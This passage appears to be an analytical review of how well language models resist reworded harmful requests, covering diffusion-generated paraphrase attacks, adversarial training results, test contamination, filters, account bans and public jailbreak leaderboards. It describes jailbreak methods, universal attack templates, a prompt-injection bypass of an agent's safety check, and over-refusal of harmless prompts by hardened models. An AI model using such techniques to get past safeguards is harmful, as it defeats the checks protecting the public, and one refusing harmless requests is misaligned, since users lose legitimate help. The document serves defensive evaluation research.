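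The second term uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions on ordinary conversations *b* have moved from those of the original model $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. Leaving out such a term can ruin a model. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that, after one round of a related training method, a Llama model answered 76% of the harmless prompts in XSTest when trained with a similar term and none when trained without it.

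### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues justify the use of a diffusion model with a theorem. If $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the average loss when the diffusion model writes the requests, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

*M* is the largest absolute value the loss can take. $\varepsilon$ limits the generator's gap used in Lüdke and colleagues' bound, which is the largest difference in probability for any set of requests, averaged here over all harmful replies. The proof uses the standard fact that if a quantity always lies between −*M* and *M*, moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability changes its average by at most $2M\varepsilon$. With *M* = 5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1.

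The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on Hu and colleagues' training. They don't estimate $\varepsilon$, and the large differences between generators in Lüdke and colleagues' tests suggest that it depends heavily on the diffusion model. The loss is also unbounded, since log *p* falls without bound as *p* approaches zero. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss would give a value for *M*, but they removed the earlier method's loss thresholds because robustness improved without them.

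Selecting the best 16 of 1,000 requests causes a bigger problem. Even if the diffusion model were perfect, so that $\varepsilon$ was zero before selection, the selected kind of request would have a probability of about 1.6% in natural language and 100% in the training set. That makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.984 and the bound about 1.97*M*. Two averages between −*M* and *M* can't differ by more than 2*M*, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing after selection, and only the experiments can show whether DAT works.

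### Results by attack

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours. The attack columns give worst-of-N scores in percent, and "any attack" combines them with 1,000 repetitions of the original wording. The last column gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered. "Embedding changes only" is continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method that DAT builds on. "Variants only" leaves out the embedding changes.

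| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Random character changes | Diffusion variants | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| Embedding changes only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| Variants only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
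| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 75 |
| Embedding changes only | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 39 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46 |

DAT has by far the lowest score in the "any attack" column, and nearly all of its lead comes from the diffusion variants. On the other attacks it does about as well as MixAT.

After training, Llama's scores on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science stayed within a point of the original model's, while Qwen's fell by between 1.6 and 4.6 points. Over-refusal is the larger drawback, as the DAT version of Qwen answered only 46% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 75%.

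### Testing the coverage explanation

If refusals are brittle because training lacked certain wordings, adding those wordings should make refusals less brittle. DAT tests this, and its most useful comparison is with training on embedding changes only, which applies the same kind of training to a fixed set of requests. Adding the variants reduced the attack success rate with diffusion variants from 88% to 32% on Llama and from 92% to 14% on Qwen. A general increase in refusals can't explain the Llama result, because both versions answered 46% of the harmless prompts. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. On Llama, for instance, DAT used half the learning rate and put more weight on preserving ordinary behaviour.

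The model trained only on diffusion variants resisted such variants but failed on 88% of behaviours under random character changes. Training only on embedding changes had the opposite result. Wordings missing from the training data therefore seem to be one of several causes of brittleness.

More variants per behaviour also helped. As the number rose from 1 to 16, success with diffusion variants on Llama fell from 54% to 22%, while compliance with harmless prompts stayed at about 40%. (The main table gives 32% for what appears to be the same setting, perhaps because the models compared had different levels of compliance.)

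Training on more variants was not enough by itself. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on the 16 lowest-scoring variants per behaviour, diffusion variants still broke 61% of behaviours, compared with 54% after training on a single high-scoring variant per behaviour. They conclude that the training prompts must come from the part of natural language that produces harmful replies. A simpler explanation is that a model learns most from prompts on which it currently fails. Some low-scoring variants may also have been harmless requests, since nobody checked their meaning, and learning to refuse those teaches a model nothing about harm.

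*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment without diffusion. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite harmful requests, rewarding rewrites that drew a harmful reply that still served the original request. It then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the rewrites, and repeated the procedure with prompts from PAIR instead. Across five kinds of attack, the average harmfulness score fell by 43% with the rewrites and 29% with the PAIR prompts. The PAIR-trained model improved sharply on PAIR and much less on attacks that work differently. So the choice of training prompts affects robustness, although comparing two pools can't show whether their variety or some other difference was responsible.

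### Better safety or a better fit to the test

Suppose LLaDA tends to put a sentence or two of background before a question. A book-club assistant trained on LLaDA's variants might learn to refuse questions about the murderer only when they come with background. It would do very well on a fresh pool of LLaDA variants but still answer a question without background, such as "Who did it?"

The three training studies differ in how much their tests share with their training.

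| | DAT | Adversarial Self-Distillation | CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful seeds | HarmBench for training, JailbreakBench for testing | The same two sets | BeaverTails for training, new BeaverTails prompts and JailbreakBench for testing |
| Source of the attack prompts | LLaDA for training, LLaDA and other attacks for testing | Mostly the same attacks for both, including LLaDA | A trained rewriter for training, five other attacks for testing |
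| Judge | Souly and colleagues' for both | Souly and colleagues' for both | Souly and colleagues' scoring for both, with a second judge for some tests |

DAT's training and test seeds are separate, but the two lists are similar in topic and style, and JailbreakBench took some of its behaviours from HarmBench. The overlap in generators is more serious. LLaDA is the only diffusion model that Hu and colleagues list, so the column where DAT improved most uses the same generator as training. The judge that selected the training variants also decided which test replies were harmful. If it misses some style of harmful answer, training wouldn't correct it and the test wouldn't reveal it.

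Akhondzadeh and colleagues later tested the released DAT models with their own software and a new LLaDA pool. The table compares the two sets of results, again as percentages of JailbreakBench's behaviours.

| Model | PAIR, original test | PAIR, re-test | Diffusion variants, original test | Diffusion variants, re-test | Any attack, original test | Any attack, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
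| Llama 3 8B | 30 | 70 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 15 | 56 | 94 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 9 | 48 | 92 | 92 | 94 | 98 |
| Llama 3 8B with DAT | 8 | 38 | 32 | 15 | 36 | 47 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45 | 92 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B with DAT | 0 | 35 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 44 |

Their version of PAIR was stronger against every model, so the increase isn't specific to DAT. DAT also kept its large lead over LAT and Circuit Breakers in the "any attack" column. But PAIR uses another language model to reword requests, so it is the closest attack here to a paraphraser that DAT hadn't trained on. DAT reduced PAIR's success rate on Llama from 70% to 38%, compared with a reduction from 99% to 15% for LLaDA variants. Part of this difference would appear even without any fitting to the generator, because PAIR adapts to its target and a fixed pool of variants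 doesn't. DAT probably gives real protection against reworded requests, but less than the LLaDA column suggests.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also examined how the models refuse by sending the original harmful requests 100,000 times in total. The untrained Qwen gave 99,699 distinct replies. The DAT version gave 268, and a single refusal made up 99.7% of the total. A judge can easily recognise a uniform refusal, so DAT probably gets fewer false alarms than models with more varied replies, which makes it look better than it should in a worst-of-N comparison.

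The uniform refusal also seems rather shallow. When the testers supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful reply and let the model continue, the DAT version of Qwen no longer refused outright. It mostly repeated itself or stopped, and in a small share of cases it complied. The DAT version of Llama still refused 16% of the time. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' own method preserved more refusals than DAT on Qwen but fewer on Llama, and Qwen trained with it answered even fewer harmless prompts than the DAT version did.

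### Requirements for a held-out test

New seeds are the easiest requirement to meet. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach and colleagues split JailbreakBench's behaviours into 60 for training their generator and 40 for testing it, with each category equally represented. They checked the results with a second judge, and finally one of the researchers labelled replies without knowing which attack or model had produced them. The same precautions would work equally well for testing a defence.

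The test also needs a generator that played no part in training, preferably of a different type. A pool from Dream wouldn't be a hard test because Dream has a poor record against hardened models. A generator that learns from the target's replies is a much harder test. Limbach and colleagues used one on a Llama 2 model trained with embedding changes. On the 40 new behaviours, variants from an untuned diffusion model succeeded 23% of the time, and variants from the tuned generator succeeded 53% of the time. They didn't test DAT, but the result shows how much testing with a fixed pool can overstate a model's robustness.

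Automatic attacks may still miss what people would write. According to JailbreakBench's own judge, prompts that PAIR and GCG had produced against other models succeeded against the CHASE model 0% of the time, but role-play prompts written by hand succeeded 27.8% of the time. None of the three studies used paraphrases by ordinary people. Testing a few hundred such paraphrases, from writers who had seen neither the training pool nor the model's replies, would show whether the training carries over to human wording.

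Harmless requests matter as much, and the result can depend on which ones are chosen. The CHASE model refused none of 100 everyday instructions, which came from the same collection as the harmless examples in its training. On XSTest it refused 56%, including most prompts about games and fiction. The DAT version of Qwen refused 56% of XSTest's harmless questions about historical events, though the original model had refused none of them.

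Xue and colleagues found that closely matched harmless examples also help during training. A Llama model trained on refusals mixed with about 22,000 general instructions refused 96% of both JailbreakBench's harmless requests and school mathematics problems. When they replaced the general instructions with 248 harmless requests made from the harmful training examples, these rates fell to 56% and 1%. The attack success rate on JailbreakBench's harmful requests rose only from 0% to 3%. A held-out test would need different matched requests to avoid again sharing material with the training data.

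### Public benchmarks in training data

Even a careful test loses value once developers train on it. Hu and colleagues point out that Circuit Breakers' training included XSTest, so its 67% result in the table probably measures performance on familiar prompts. A public pool of paraphrases would be especially easy to train on, since it would hold thousands of variants of each seed prompt.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows how large the effect might be. It compares Llama Guard and other guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new private ones. Every model did worse on the new prompts. One of IBM's models dropped only 6.5 percentage points, but Nvidia's fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. The new prompts may have been harder, though that alone wouldn't explain why some models lost so much more than others.

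Testing an older model can help show whether a newer model fails less often on a public pool because its seeds are easier or because the model is familiar with them. Suppose a model that predates the public pool fails on 30% of the pool's seeds and 32% of the seeds in a new pool of the same kind, while a newer model fails on 5% and 25%. The pools are about equally hard for the older model, so most of the newer model's 20-point gap probably comes from familiarity with the public pool or something very similar.

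Keeping the variants private prevents developers from copying them directly into training data. Lüdke and colleagues and Limbach and colleagues both withhold their generated prompts, mainly to limit misuse. But outsiders can't check whether withheld variants kept the meaning of the original prompts. A private pool also doesn't stay independent of training data if its generator is public, because a developer who trains on LLaDA's output may do well on a private LLaDA pool without having seen any of its prompts.

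## What a paraphrase score says about a deployed system

Most of the scores so far describe a bare model, but people who use a commercial chatbot deal with a larger system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists refusal training, filters on requests and replies, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before it answers as safeguards. Providers can also limit how many requests an account sends, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These measures all affect what someone could achieve with 2,000 rewordings of a request.

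### The protections around a model

An input classifier is a separate model that tries to recognise harmful requests before the chatbot answers them. An unusual wording may get past both the classifier and the chatbot. Rewording should help less against an output classifier, which checks the reply, because usable instructions look much the same whatever the question. But a paraphrase that asks for a story may still get a reply in a style that classifiers tend to miss.

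Suppose 2% of a seed's variants would get a harmful reply from the model without any filters. An input classifier stops 90% of those variants, and an output classifier catches 90% of the remaining harmful replies. Then 0.02% of variants succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 2,000 independent tries falls from nearly 100% to 33%. If the output classifier instead misses every harmful reply that the input classifier let through, the chance is still 98%. A second filter therefore helps only if it catches some of the attempts that the first one misses.

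*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, reports how often four systems blocked plainly worded harmful requests before the model wrote anything. The table gives the percentages for the more technical of the report's two sets of requests.

| System | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
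| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8 | 80.6 | 19.9 | 5.6 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8 | 97.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9 | 80.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues then searched for universal jailbreaks, attack templates that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests on a subject. A random search found none for biology on any system, and biology is the only subject on which all four systems blocked most requests early. But early blocking can't explain all the results, because GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only 2.8% of the chemical requests early and had no universal jailbreaks for chemistry, while Grok 4.5 blocked 38.9% and had some. GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals or its later checks must have stopped the rest.

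Rate limits mostly cost an attacker time. At 100 requests a day, 2,000 tries take 20 days. Bans can matter much more. If each try has a chance *a* of succeeding and a chance *d* of getting the account closed, the chance that a success comes first is

$$\frac{a}{a+d}$$

With *a* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.01, this is about 9%, compared with 86.5% for 2,000 uninterrupted tries. But opening 20 accounts raises it to 85%, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to get a new account.

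Bans also don't prevent failures spread over many users. If 2,000 members each ask the book-club assistant once, in their own words, who the murderer is, no account looks suspicious, and with the same *a*, about two of them learn the name.

Someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately faces none of these outside protections. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open models without safety classifiers, and proprietary ones through their developers' services. Six of the seven targets in Lüdke and colleagues' study were open models, so testing them without such protections was realistic. A determined user could also train the model not to refuse, as the makers of uncensored Llama models have done, and would then not need paraphrases.

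### What a pool of single prompts misses

A bare-model score overstates how vulnerable many hosted systems are because it leaves out the protections above. It can also understate their vulnerability, because people can react to refusals, unlike a fixed pool of paraphrases. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office ran covert tests in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok first refused the testers and then helped them plan attacks. There were only four tests, too few to show how often this happens. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram even trains its members in jailbreaking.

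Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a large gap between the results of a fixed test and those of a human attacker, although the case concerns instructions hidden in web content, not refusals of a user's request. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each against an automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for that system, and it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Even if all 720 runs had been independent, they would only have shown that the success rate was below about 0.4% for attacks like those tested.

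Tools also affect how often a model refuses. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues sent the same harmful requests to eight open models under several conditions. In one, the models had no tools and answered in text. In another, they could see suitable tools but were told to answer in text. In a third, they were told to use the tools. The table gives the percentage of requests that each of four models refused.

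| Model | No tools | Tools visible, told to answer in text | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

Refusal rates fell in all eight models from the first condition to the last, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B look equally safe in conversation but behave very differently once they can use tools, which a paraphrase test in a chat window would miss. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, since a judge model labelled the text replies, while a program checked for calls to the relevant tools in the tool conditions.

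The models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, but a refusal required a stronger signal of harm. In the threshold model described earlier, tools would raise $\theta$. Suppose wording can shift a request's score by at most 1. Rewording could then bring a request that scores 9 below a threshold of 8.5, but not below a threshold of 5. Refusals that hold up in conversation might therefore depend on wording once the model has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, but GCG's strings of odd tokens broke refusals more often, and in fewer steps, when tools were involved.

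### Three public evaluations

Three public evaluations from 2026 measure safeguards in quite different ways.

| | FAR.AI | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Chance of a break within one attempt | Weighted mean of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered |
| Longer conversations | Fixed follow-up messages only | Yes | Not part of the headline measure |
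| Harmless requests in the score | No | No | Yes |

FAR.AI's toolkit combines 67 common techniques, such as role-play and translation. Timm and colleagues used it to produce 1,000 random templates, and an experienced red-teamer specified 500 more. They first tried each template on a few requests, then tested only the promising ones on all 72 requests per subject. The results are from July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released newer models since then.

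| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Among 500 expert templates | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's templates did far better even though nobody had tuned them to any of the four systems. Random search can evidently miss a lot, and so may a diffusion model that writes variants without feedback.

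The $58 is simply the total spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculate a second cost, for an attacker who tries templates in random order and stops at the first that works. It is roughly

$$\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per template}\times\text{templates per success}\times\text{redundancy}$$

The last factor raises the cost if the successful templates are near-duplicates. The two formulas can rank subjects differently. Cyber attacks are Grok 4.5's cheapest subject under the first, at $24, but under the second they cost $206, more than any other subject for which the search found a universal jailbreak.

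The redundancy factor is hard to justify as part of this attacker's costs. If 60 of 1,000 templates work, someone trying them in random order will need about 16 tries on average to find one that works, whether or not the 60 resemble one another. The factor makes more sense as a guide to how many separate weaknesses the developer has to fix. Neither cost estimate accounts for bans, rate limits or the attacker's labour, and both assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The $14,000 is a lower bound only for a search with this toolkit.

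Rewording is only a small part of this test. Timm and colleagues' standard covers static attacks, which don't adapt to the target's replies. They would count a single rewrite by a language model as static, and variants from an unsteered diffusion model would qualify too. However, a variant that rewords one request can't be a universal jailbreak, because it is no use for the other 71 requests. Testing with a pool of diffusion variants would instead measure the cost of getting a single answer. If each try costs 5 cents and one in 1,000 succeeds, an answer costs $50 on average, which may be all that an attacker with one question needs to pay.

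A system with no universal jailbreaks can still fail occasionally, as Claude Fable 5 did in the red-team study mentioned earlier, where a persuasive rewording succeeded in 0.42% of attempts.

Gray Swan reports such occasional failures directly. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Both models resisted chemical weapons attacks somewhat better. The test items include single prompts and longer conversations, and are kept private so they don't end up in training data.

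The company collects attacks through public competitions, so they draw on human ingenuity that a diffusion pool lacks. In its late November competition, break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Skill seems to matter a lot. In one set of totals, participants broke a model in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success.

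People who compete to break a model presumably reword requests all the time, but the published rate doesn't separate rewording from other techniques. A pool of diffusion-generated paraphrases could add many wordings of each item, which would show whether a 1.4% break rate means that every item fails occasionally or that a few fail often.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement. A pool of diffusion-generated paraphrases would add a separate measure of how much the refusals depend on wording.

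Artificial Analysis already publishes such a measure for ordinary decisions. Its Decision Index includes a test called AA-Symmetry, which checks whether a model's decision stays the same when someone moves or rewords the options. A similar test for refusals would be easy to interpret, provided that the rewordings still made the same request.

### Usable answers and harmless requests

Instructions for a weapon are dangerous only if someone can use them, but abuse or encouragement to self-harm can hurt the reader without containing any useful information. A score that counts every compliant reply therefore overstates the danger from instructions, because it includes ones that no one could use. Counting only useful replies avoids this problem but can miss abuse and encouragement to self-harm.

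Timm and colleagues deal with the first kind. Their judge checks whether the reply complies, whether it addresses the original goal, and how many of the expected harmful details it contains. When people checked 600 replies, they rejected those in which the attack had distorted the goal, a precaution that Lüdke and colleagues' study lacks. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful replies and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

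A false-alarm rate of 2.3% would ruin a worst-of-2,000 score, but it hardly affects the count of universal jailbreaks, because a template has to succeed on 54 of 72 requests to qualify. Misses matter more for that count. A template that really works 90% of the time would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the published one.

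Even a detailed reply may be wrong or add little to what the attacker could already do, and Timm and colleagues measure neither. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system that would partly address this. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to use. A paraphrase that works for one request would presumably get a low grade for scope, even if it were easy to use.

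A model that refused every request would score perfectly on measures that count only harmful replies, with a break rate of 0% and no universal jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's test, Claude Fable 5 blocked every plainly worded harmful request before generating a reply. That is a good result, but the leaderboard doesn't measure whether the same filter would also block a chemistry student's homework questions.

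An average that includes harmless requests can still reward a model for refusing everything. Suppose an index gives refusals of harmful requests a weight of 70% and answers to harmless ones 30%. A model that refuses everything scores 70, while a more useful model that refuses 60% of the harmful requests and answers 90% of the harmless ones scores 69. Publishing both rates is safer, as Scale Labs does for its FORTRESS benchmark. Scale Labs ranks models only by their risk score but shows the over-refusal score next to it, so readers would notice a model that refused everything.

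The choice of harmless requests also matters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* lists the XSTest set as saturated, which presumably means it no longer separates the best models well. In a paraphrase test, the harmless requests need rewording too, since models sometimes refuse a harmless question only because of its wording. Some subjects don't divide neatly into harmful and harmless. Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026) points out that the same chemistry answer can support either research or an attack.

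### Paraphrase robustness as a minimum requirement

Rewording a request takes no technical skill, so a system that rewording can defeat offers little protection against anyone who persists. This is a good reason to make some paraphrase robustness a minimum requirement. FAR.AI argues similarly for its own standard. If an automated search that takes little compute can find a weakness, the developer can find and fix it too. And since attackers refused by one model can try another, raising the weakest systems to a common minimum may prevent more harm than improving the strongest.

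A test can be a minimum requirement without proving that a system is safe. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model* describes an early version of its tests as having only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a problem but a good one doesn't rule problems out. A paraphrase test can work the same way.

One objection is that developers would meet the requirement by making their models refuse more. This is a serious concern, since one model trained on diffusion variants answered fewer than half of XSTest's harmless prompts. Requiring models to answer a minimum share of reworded harmless requests would prevent this. The requirement also shouldn't demand zero failures, because a larger pool of paraphrases or a single mistake by the judge could then change the result. It would be better to limit the share of faithful paraphrases that succeed against the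 whole deployed system, after people have checked the successes.

Critics could also argue that such a requirement misdirects testers' limited time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that good security benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build. If the worst failures come from agents with tools or from skilled people who adapt, that time would be better spent testing for those failures than trying more rewordings on a chatbot. Rodríguez and colleagues' results support this, because refusal rates in conversation poorly predicted which models would refuse once they had tools.

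Cost is a weaker objection to a small test than it seems. At 5 cents a reply, 100 variants of 100 seeds cost $500. The test can run unattended, and people need to read only the replies the judge flags. Testers can also give the same variants to a model with tools, which would show whether the two weaknesses combine. Going from 100 to 2,000 variants per seed raises the cost to $10,000 and produces many more flagged replies to read, but it adds no new conversations, tools or files to the test. That money would probably be better spent on people who can adapt their attacks to the system.
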